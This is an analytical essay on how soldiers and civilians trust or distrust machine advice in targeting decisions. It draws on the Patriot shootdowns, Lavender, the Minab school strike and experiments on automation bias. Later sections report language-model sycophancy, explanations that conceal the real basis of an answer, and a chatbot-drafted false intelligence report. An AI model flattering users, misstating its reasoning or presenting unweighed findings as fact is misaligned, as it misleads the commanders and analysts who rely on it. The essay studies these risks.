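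The Army had received warnings. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that the encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. So the military knew that one of the crews' main safeguards was unreliable, yet the crews' training gave little attention to false alarms.

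John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, took a harsher view of this training. He wrote in a paper quoted by Breaking Defense that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. The British inquiry called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a crew can complete every required course without learning when the machine is likely to be wrong.

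Patriot's automatic settings were also based on the planning assumption that the sky would be full of enemy missiles. A crew facing dozens of them would have to trust the software because nobody could examine each one in time. But the Iraqis fired few missiles, and coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* observes that when this assumption proved wrong, the soldiers were in no position to question the sensor readings.

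The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. This would have helped the Patriot crews in 2003 if they had also had better information. But more operator control might lead to more deaths in a heavy missile attack, and the officers of the Vincennes already had plenty of control when they shot down an airliner.

### Why famous cases mislead about frequency

The same Patriot force engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. Far fewer people remember these engagements than remember the shootdown of the Tornado.

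Whether Patriot's record looks good depends on what one counts. If the nine missiles and the two friendly aircraft were its only engagements, nine of its 11 targets (82%) were real enemies, which is poor for a weapon that kills whoever it hits. But it shot down only two aircraft in about 41,000 friendly sorties, or one in 20,500. Neither figure gives the chance that a crew would have been right to overrule it on a particular night.

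Nobody can calculate even this much for most machine advice, because inquiries mostly examine disasters and a few narrow escapes. When a system is right and an officer accepts its answer, there is no accident to investigate. An officer who wrongly rejects good advice may lose an opportunity without ever finding out, and a missile that hits an empty building by mistake may produce no complaint.

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US forces used AI-enabled software to help strike 13,000 targets in the first month of the American war on Iran, which began in February 2026. If 1% of those targets were mistakes, that would be 130, and most people could name only one. At a congressional hearing covered by Military Times, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, asked how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands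 of strikes. Larry Lewis, who had briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot two decades earlier, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the answer afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged".

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The Israeli army has used Lavender, a system that searches large databases of suspected combatants, to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine cited six Israeli intelligence officers in reporting that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The army denied using a machine to decide who was a militant and said that analysts examined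 each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the original account. They think reports of approvals within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels human commanders accepted. They say this in a footnote that cites one press report, so it does not settle the matter.

The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. According to +972, Lavender gave each person a score, and commanders set the score above which someone could become a target. An officer might then spend 20 seconds on a name because a commander had, in effect, already decided how much confidence was enough. According to the same report, a sample check found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong.

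Checking the target's sex would catch few of these mistakes. It would stop a strike on a woman whom Lavender had flagged in error, but not on a male rescue worker carrying a militant's old phone. A longer check was also more practical than it might seem. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. Sixty analysts working ten-hour days could finish the longer check in three weeks.

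If commanders chose the threshold, the best time to challenge it was before anyone applied it to thousands of people. An officer at a screen could reject one name but could not easily tell that the threshold was too low. Feldstein made a similar point about civilian harm at the hearing, saying that if commanders decide beforehand how much is acceptable, the machine works within limits people have set. Lavender is hard to place in the table because the army has not published how often the system was right, how often officers rejected its suggestions or what happened when they did.

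### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Just Security reports that experts found the missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, which no other country in the conflict is known to operate. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, which the United States denies.

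The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, satellite images show the two in a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had a separate entrance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had its own website, so anyone who checked online could have found evidence against targeting it.

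A US general from outside Central Command submitted a report on the strike in April, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Explanations of how the school became a target therefore come mainly from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

Those officials blame old intelligence first. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that much of the data behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old because analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets before fixed sites. One analyst reportedly noticed the changes at Minab in 2019. But Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that the analyst's note went into a system not connected to the main targeting database.

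Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to the officials, the Pentagon's databases also carried alerts that the intelligence on some targets was badly out of date, and senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency". The third charge is over-reliance on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. Bloomberg reported that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

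Ignoring an alert and relying too much on Maven are opposite mistakes. Commanders who bypassed an alert overrode software that was right. Staff who relied on Maven to flag problems took the lack of a warning as reassurance, which Kahn and colleagues call an error of omission. Both could have happened, since according to the reports the alerts came from the targeting databases and Maven gave no warning. The remedies differ, because better alerts are of little use to a commander who is already dismissing them. If most of the records were old, most may also have carried alerts, so an alert would not have singled out the school.

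According to Outlook India, Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence points to a failure in its software. This is compatible with what the officials say. If Maven was never meant to detect old records, the staff were relying on a check that nobody was doing. A source cited in the Bloomberg report says Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. That suggests such a check was feasible, though it doesn't show that Palantir had promised one.

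It is still unknown whether any AI model helped put the school on the target list. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack it. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame, and that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, an Anthropic official said the company had not validated the model for compiling target lists and could not see how the military was using it. These reports do not show that Claude processed the Minab site, and the Pentagon has not disclosed what the approving commander saw, how long the review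 took or whether the software displayed a confidence level.

Outsiders may not find out soon. The law that requires the Pentagon to report civilian casualties each year does not specifically require it to say whether AI contributed. By early July the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed review that normally follows a notable strike. One of Cohen's sources linked this to the agency's unwelcome assessment of the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, after which Hegseth dismissed its director. A US official said instead that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the review.

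### Evidence, time and permission to disagree

The congressional hearing opened with a case that involved no machine. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, the US squad leader Nick Ellison came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had seen the evidence himself, had a moment to act on it and had the authority to keep his soldiers from shooting.

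Petrov had all three as well, though his evidence was thinner. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they had no independent information and their training discouraged waiting. On the Vincennes, the evidence was available and officers were free to speak, but they had under four minutes, and nobody put the altitude readings together for the captain. Permission to disagree is of little use to someone who cannot check the machine. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the hearing, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

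Time pressure also has different causes. If a missile had been incoming, the Patriot crew would have had a minute to respond, whatever their superiors wanted. Officials told Bloomberg that time was short at Minab because the administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault, which struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The target was a building, so commanders could have left it off the first day's list while somebody looked at a recent photograph.

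## Do military personnel trust machine advice too much or too little?

Incidents such as the Patriot shootdowns cannot show whether crews more often trust a machine too much or too little. Experiments can count both mistakes, because researchers know when the advice is wrong and see whether each person follows it. In the few military experiments, soldiers often disregard the machine, which seems to contradict civilian experiments, where people often defer to it.

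Whether someone trusts advice too much depends on how good the advice is and what else the person knows. Suppose an officer working alone identifies aircraft correctly 77% of the time. Following a program that is right 90% of the time would usually make the officer more accurate. But if a question has two possible answers and the program is right only half the time, its advice is no better than a coin toss, and the officer should ignore it.

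### West Point cadets and wrong advice

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from an earlier survey in nine countries. The civilians were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most test rounds they then received a recommendation from a source described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

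In the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. These figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets switched 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and experience of AI. Cadets were about half as likely to be misled, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

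Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The number of rounds casts doubt on this conclusion. If 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four in nine came with AI advice, there would be about 524 easy rounds with advice, close to the 516 the study counts. The total must therefore include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. The study apparently counted cadets as rejecting correct advice when they correctly called an aircraft friendly, learned that the algorithm agreed and kept their answer.

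A rough correction suggests that the cadets accepted about half of the good advice that contradicted their first answers. About half of the 516 rounds, or 258, would have had correct advice. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, they already agreed with that advice in about 199 rounds and disagreed in about 59. The study's counts imply that they switched to the right answer in about 29 of those 59. The true share may be lower, because the time limit probably made their first answers worse than in practice.

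By the same calculation, wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer in about 199 rounds, and the cadets switched to the wrong answer in 20 of them, or one in ten. They were much more willing to accept advice that corrected a wrong answer, perhaps because they were less sure of their wrong answers. Even when they refused a correction, they were not necessarily at fault, since the advice was right only about half the time and anyone reasonably good at the task would have done best to ignore it. The experiment cannot show that cadets undervalue a good system, because the system they used was unreliable.

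The cadets did pay attention to how the researchers described the source. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the source was described as having completed extensive testing and training on such aircraft, and 4.6% of the time when it was described as still undergoing them. The civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets (6.5% and 6.1%). The contrast is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the study's summary table puts the cadets' overall switching rate at 14%, about twice these figures.

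Kahn and colleagues call the two descriptions "high confidence" and "low confidence", which is easy to misread. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reported that cadets were more likely to look at the tool's own confidence indicators, but the source never gave a confidence level for a particular aircraft. Participants knew only whether it had finished testing, not how often it had been right. Paying attention to testing is sensible, although in this experiment the well-tested source was no more accurate than the other.

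### Did training make the difference?

The cadets' lower error rate may be due to West Point's teaching, which includes AI and its limits, but it may also be due to the three years between the two surveys. The civilians took theirs in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little since then, but they did not test a new civilian sample.

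The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing loses little by switching to the machine's answer. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill.

The cadets knew considerably more about AI, but in the adjusted analysis, AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice. West Point also selects its students, and more than half of the 529 cadets invited did not take part. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to train some cadets and not others. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the study, told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

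The civilian comparison group came from a larger study of 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which found that reliance on AI rose and then fell as people knew more about it. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers on its advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with average knowledge and experience, and fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know.

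The curve fits the idea that a short introduction to AI could make officers more credulous, but it does not prove it, because the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. The right-hand end of the curve also rests on few respondents, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. Changing an answer on the AI's advice is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI made better use of its advice, and their accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 70%.

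### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to a real decision to use force. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a working AI targeting system. They used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

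*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was widest when the strike was likely to cause heavy civilian harm. These results went against the common fear that officers will approve whatever a machine proposes. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, written before the results, left open whether personnel would defer to the machine or prefer human analysts.

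The West Point and Israeli studies measured different kinds of aversion. The cadets chose whether to keep or change their own answers, and it hardly mattered to them whether the advice came from a person or a program. The Israeli participants chose whether to act on information from a person or a machine, and they preferred people. An officer could show both patterns by trusting a human analyst more than a program and their own judgment more than either.

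Preferring the human source is a mistake only if the program is at least as reliable. An officer who has worked with good analysts and never seen the program tested has a reason to trust the analysts more. The officer may also prefer an analyst because he or she can ask the analyst where a report came from and what would change it.

### Trainee officers, war colleges and imagined systems

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes an experiment funded by the Australian Army in which participants could see the target for themselves. In it, 81 trainee officers from all three services played a gunner protecting colleagues. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. Participants could aim with a mouse and shoot. Some clips had labels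 like those an object-recognition AI would add, and some of the labels were wrong.

The labels had no statistically significant effect. The first 54 participants apparently ignored them, and the researchers suspected the picture was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still made no detectable difference. In the blurred clips, participants did slightly better with wrong labels (72.2%) than with correct ones (69.4%). With so few people, the margin of error on that comparison is at least 12 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

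An accurate label could have helped the trainees a great deal. The researchers estimate that, in clear footage, trainees correctly shot a figure in military clothing about 94% of the time when he carried a rifle, but correctly held fire only about 32% of the time when he carried an oddly shaped camera. These estimates are for clips with wrong labels, but those for correctly labeled clips are almost the same. The researchers describe the trainees as hesitant to shoot, but these figures suggest that they often shot when they should have held fire.

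The trainees had good reason to ignore the labels, though. A second account of the same experiment, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, adds that the briefing warned participants that labels might be wrong. Wrong labels were about as common as right ones, and many participants said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. For future trials, the researchers suggest a system that is right 80% of the time, which would give participants labels worth using.

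Civilians can also turn against a program after seeing it err. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it afterwards, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Dropping a program after one error is reasonable if the error reveals a fault that affects its other results, but not if the program was never expected to be perfect and the alternative makes more mistakes.

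Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imagined AI-enabled technology in a major war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, its precision and the degree of human control, which let Lushenko estimate the effect of each on trust separately.

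On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for strikes, and international regulation also raised their trust. Lushenko argues that this contradicts the idea that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results show that they can name sensible conditions for trust when they have time to think. But the descriptions also included how many civilians died and how far the technology had contributed to the mission, which a commander does not yet know when deciding whether to accept a recommendation.

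### Civilians who gave way

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found much more deference in two experiments on simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a series of pictures for less than a second each, all with symbols marking them as allies or enemies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an ally or an enemy and decide whether to fire. A robot or an on-screen agent then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their decision.

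When the machine disagreed, participants reversed their decisions about 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to 50%. The researchers had told them that the machine might be wrong and shown them pictures of civilians killed in drone strikes. The Australian trainees had received a similar warning and ignored the labels, so a warning alone cannot explain either result.

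Part of the gap between these figures and those of Horowitz and Kahn comes from how the researchers counted. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the machine disagreed, while Horowitz and Kahn counted all rounds with advice from a human or an AI. Their 9,000 adults changed their answers in 23% of those rounds. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it contradicted the first answer about half the time. If people changed their answers only when contradicted, they did so in about 46% of disagreements. The same calculation raises the West Point cadets' rate from 14% to about 28%. The groups still differ, but by less than in the published percentages.

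Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026), of the Wharton School, found a similar pattern outside the military. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender." They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, such as the price of a ball when a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more. Many could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles incorrectly.

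People consulted the assistant on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, when the assistant was right, people with access to it were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it, and when it was wrong, they were 15 points less accurate. Access also made people more confident, even though some of the assistant's answers were false.

A second experiment added a time limit, which made people worse at the puzzles when they worked alone. A correct assistant made up for much of that loss, but a faulty one still lowered accuracy. People had also followed wrong answers without a deadline, so time pressure was not the only cause. In a third experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved performance but did not eliminate the pattern.

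### Why the results differ

The experiments gave people very different means of checking the machine.

| Study | Decision | Evidence besides the advice | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Is this aircraft friendly? | A brief view of the aircraft and a guide to its features | Cadets seldom followed wrong advice |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Shoot this person? | The filmed scene | Labels had no detectable effect |
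| *Black Box Warfare* | Approve this strike? | The target information supplied | Approved fewer strikes when the source was the AI system |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Was this target an enemy? | Memory of a picture seen for under a second | Usually gave way when contradicted |
| Shaw and Nave | What is the answer to this puzzle? | The puzzle itself | Often adopted wrong answers |

How much people defer to a machine depends a good deal on the task. A trainee watching someone raise a rifle can recognise it without a label, but a participant trying to recall a symbol can check the machine's advice only against a fading memory. This suggests that military staff will defer most when they cannot see the underlying evidence, as is usual in a headquarters far from the target. But people who can check the advice do not always do so. The puzzle solvers had everything they needed to find the right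 answer, yet many accepted a wrong one because working it out took effort.

None of the military experiments repeated the memory task or the puzzles with soldiers, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from the people rather than the tasks. Cadets might follow the machine's advice as often as students do when they can no longer see the picture.

Participants who had just seen pictures of dead civilians still deferred to a machine that gave random advice, so high stakes do not always make people more careful. In *Black Box Warfare*, the stakes may have mattered simply by raising the certainty required for a strike. Suppose an officer thinks the human analysts are right 92% of the time and the system 85%. If the officer requires 80% certainty for a strike with little risk to civilians, both sources are good enough. If greater risk raises the requirement to 90%, only the analysts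 are, and if a crowded building raises it to 95%, neither is. The preference for people appears only when the risk to civilians is fairly high, even though the officer's opinion of the system never changes. That would be ordinary caution rather than a special fear of machines, but it would still be a mistake if the officer had no good reason to rate the system lower.

Time pressure is harder to assess because researchers seldom vary it alone. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment switched about three points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds could involve both less time and a less visible aircraft. The Australian trainees complained that their clips felt slow, so they may have ignored labels they would have used if rushed. Participants in *Black Box Warfare* considered strikes in a survey, so no real operation depended on their answers. Real time pressure may push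 commanders in the opposite direction, as officials suggested when they described approvals before the strike on the school in Minab.

What people say about AI is also a poor guide to how they use it. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits, more worried about its dangers, and much less inclined to think it more accurate than humans. The two groups had almost the same overall trust scores (0.61 and 0.59), yet the cadets followed wrong advice half as often. In the adjusted analysis, a person's trust score did not predict such errors. The Australians who saw blurred clips often said that the labels had helped or hindered them, but their decisions showed no clear effect. A survey in which officers say they would be sceptical therefore cannot replace a trial in which some of the advice is wrong.

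### What explanations change

In the second experiment in *Black Box Warfare*, the system showed more of the information behind its recommendation. According to the abstract, this reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Shereshevsky writes that the change eliminated the gap between the human and machine sources, but he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

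A smaller gap is an improvement only if the recommendations are worth following. If an explanation makes an officer approve 10% more of the right targets and 10% more of the wrong ones, the officer trusts the system more but is no better at telling right targets from wrong ones. To show better judgement, the officer would have to approve more of the correct recommendations without approving more of the incorrect ones.

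In civilian experiments, explanations have often made people more likely to accept a machine's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found this when people judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found something similar in a task close to a military one, in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs taken at Fort Sill, a US Army base. Telling the students why the detection aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it, even when that trust was unwarranted, perhaps because a reason for past errors can seem like evidence that the next answer will be right.

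Explanations help more when they make an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, people relied less on its wrong answers when using the explanation to spot a mistake was easier than solving the maze themselves. A targeting officer who reads "Identified as a barracks from a photograph taken in 2013" has an obvious reason to ask for a newer picture, whereas "93% match with known militants" gives the officer little to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review in which the best designs prompted users to verify answers independently, while simplistic or very demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust.

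### Ten rounds and ten months

The experiments lasted minutes, while an officer may use the same system every day for months. People who get ten rounds of advice that is wrong half the time quickly learn that the machine makes mistakes. If a system is right 99% of the time, an officer who handles 50 recommendations a day will get a wrong one every two days on average. If the mistakes look plausible, the officer may never notice them, and each uneventful day makes checking seem less necessary.

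Research on older kinds of automation suggests that this happens. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people do several flight tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engines. People whose system was consistently reliable missed far more of its failures than those whose system alternated between periods of high and low reliability. A later review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found the same pattern more widely. A cadet who is sceptical of machine advice could therefore become a captain who seldom checks it, after years of using a system that works well.

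This may also explain how *Black Box Warfare* could find aversion among Israeli personnel even though, according to press reports, officers spent about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender proposed. A participant who uses a replica for the first time and considers one strike carefully is in a different position from an officer near the end of a shift. The officer may also be applying a threshold that a commander set, whatever the officer thinks of the system. The experiment therefore does not disprove the reports, and its participants might have behaved differently from those officers in the field.

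Even if officers were reluctant to follow machines, the number of strikes could still rise. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. If officers approved 90% of the human process's targets, they would authorise 90 strikes a year. If they were wary of the machine and approved only 45% of its targets, they would still authorise about 8,200. Even a low error rate among those approvals would mean many more mistaken strikes than the human process could produce.

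None of the military experiments followed people through months of work with a system. An armed force could fill this gap in exercises by occasionally inserting deliberately false recommendations and counting how many the staff catch in the first week and in the sixth month. It would also need to count how many sound recommendations they reject, since staff could catch every false one by rejecting everything. Airports already use the first part of this method. Their software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags so that supervisors can see which screeners are still paying attention.

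## What changes in a headquarters when the advice comes from a machine?

Experiments on machine advice usually give one person one recommendation. In a headquarters, a recommendation passes through several people, and the officer who acts on it may not know that a machine produced it. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it.

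Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot merged public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials found the error. The story comes from unnamed sources, and the Pentagon had issued no statement about it.

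Readers of a standard intelligence report expect an analyst to have weighed its sources. The format probably gave them that impression here, although the analyst had apparently left much of the weighing to the chatbot.

### A chatbot and a junior officer

A supply captain who tells a colonel that a port will be usable by day three has a career to protect. A language model, the kind of software behind a chatbot, can give the same advice with no career at stake. It can list the faults in a general's plan as readily as those in a corporal's, so rank need not inhibit its criticism as it inhibited the officer of the deck on the submarine Greeneville.

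Staff can face an authority gradient even when the advice comes from a model. If the commander chose the system and has praised it in public, a lieutenant who doubts its output is also questioning the commander's judgement. The lieutenant then has the same reasons to stay silent as before the system was introduced.

A captain who is guessing usually shows it, perhaps by pausing or glancing at the engineer. A model can write equally orderly paragraphs about a port with a recent survey and a port with none. War on the Rocks warns that this may become harder to manage as models improve, because more coherent text can hide a weak assumption behind persuasive reasoning. Someone who built a plan also remembers which figures were guesses, while an officer reviewing a model's text has no such memory to draw on.

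A colonel can ask a captain where a date came from, and the captain can telephone the engineer who supplied it. A model will also explain its answer if asked, but the explanation is more generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed this by giving models worked examples in which the correct option was always labelled A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. A system that links each statement to a dated document avoids part of this problem, because an officer can check the document.

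Some advice is hard to check, whether it comes from a person or a machine. If a program labels a vehicle as a tank, somebody can in principle go and look, and engineers can retrain the program if it is often wrong. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, points out that plans and forecasts of enemy intent can't be checked and corrected in this way. A plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed by luck. He therefore wants commanders to judge the people and software together by how well they adapt as events unfold. That is sensible for a long campaign, but a commander deciding tonight whether to use the port has no record of how well they have adapted.

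### Agreement with the commander

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Kwik (2025) argues in *Digital Yes-Men* that in military planning it would strengthen officers' existing biases in the short term and, over time, lead the organisation to trust the system too much. The Asser Institute's summary, *Digital yes-men*, gives the example of an officer who hears that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing.

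Models' tendency to agree with their users comes from training. Models learn from human writing, which is mostly polite and affirming, and developers then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. People give higher ratings to answers that match their own beliefs, so this process rewards agreement.

Kwik's argument is theoretical, but civilian experiments support its starting point. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants and found that they gave warmer feedback on the same argument when a user said they liked it than when the user said they disliked it. The assistants also became less accurate when a user suggested a wrong answer. Later models may flatter less, or more subtly.

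Sycophancy makes a model's approval much less informative. Suppose a commander thinks a port plan has a 60% chance of being sound. If the prompt reveals that the commander likes the plan, the model might endorse 90% of sound plans and 80% of unsound ones. Its endorsement should then raise the commander's estimate only to about 63%. If the prompt doesn't reveal this, the model might endorse 80% of sound plans and 30% of unsound ones, and its endorsement should raise the estimate to 80%. The endorsement could be worded identically in both cases, so the commander may feel equally reassured.

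One remedy is to train the model on examples in which someone corrects a false assumption, and to penalise answers that agree with the user but are wrong. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reduced sycophancy by training models on simple artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true. Kwik doubts that design can ever eliminate the problem, so he also wants armed forces to train users to avoid wording that invites agreement.

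For the landing, an officer would ask for the strongest reasons against the port and the strongest against the beach, without saying which the commander prefers. This is hard because the documents can reveal the preference. Ten pages on the port and one on the beach show which plan the staff have been working on.

Asking a model only for the opposing case has the same weakness as appointing a devil's advocate, since it will argue against any plan, however good. Staff should look for objections that someone can check, such as a claim that a port's quay cannot bear the weight of a tank. They can also test the model by having two officers present the same plan in separate sessions, one claiming to favour it and the other to oppose it. If the model agrees with both, staff should disregard its opinion of the plan.

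### Searching for one answer

An officer can get misleading support from an AI system even when it doesn't flatter them or make anything up. Andrew Moore, a former director of Google's cloud AI business, became US Central Command's first adviser on AI in April 2023, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023). The Iranian outlet Young Journalists Club relays an example he gave in a 2026 interview. Someone in the military suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup truck parked nearby may be connected with military activity. They ask an AI system for evidence that the idea is true instead of testing it. Within seconds the system finds 15,000 items that appear to support the idea, but the house may still be the wrong target.

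The 15,000 matches sound overwhelming because nobody has compared them with the number an ordinary house would produce. If the databases hold three million items about the district, and half a per cent of them would match a suspicion about any house there, that number is also 15,000. Many of the matches may also repeat a single original report.

People looked only for evidence that supported their views long before they had AI, as British officials did with Iraq's weapons. But an analyst who searches by hand also reads material they weren't looking for, and may come across evidence against a planned strike, such as a photograph of children at the target's gate. A system that returns only what the user asked for removes that chance. It also produces a thick file of supporting evidence, which is harder for a colleague to challenge than a hunch.

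Conversational AI may encourage narrow searches. Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao (2024) compared it with conventional web search and found that people using the AI asked more one-sided questions. The bias grew when the researchers gave the AI an opinion that matched the user's. The participants were civilians looking into public controversies, but an analyst who uses conversational AI to look into a suspicion is in a similar position.

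The obvious remedy is to run a second search, asking what would show that the house is a family home. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) tested the same idea without computers. Students read mixed evidence on the death penalty, and telling them to be fair and unbiased did little to stop them favouring studies that supported their own view. It worked much better to ask them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. This suggests that requiring a second query will help an analyst more than an order to "keep an open mind".

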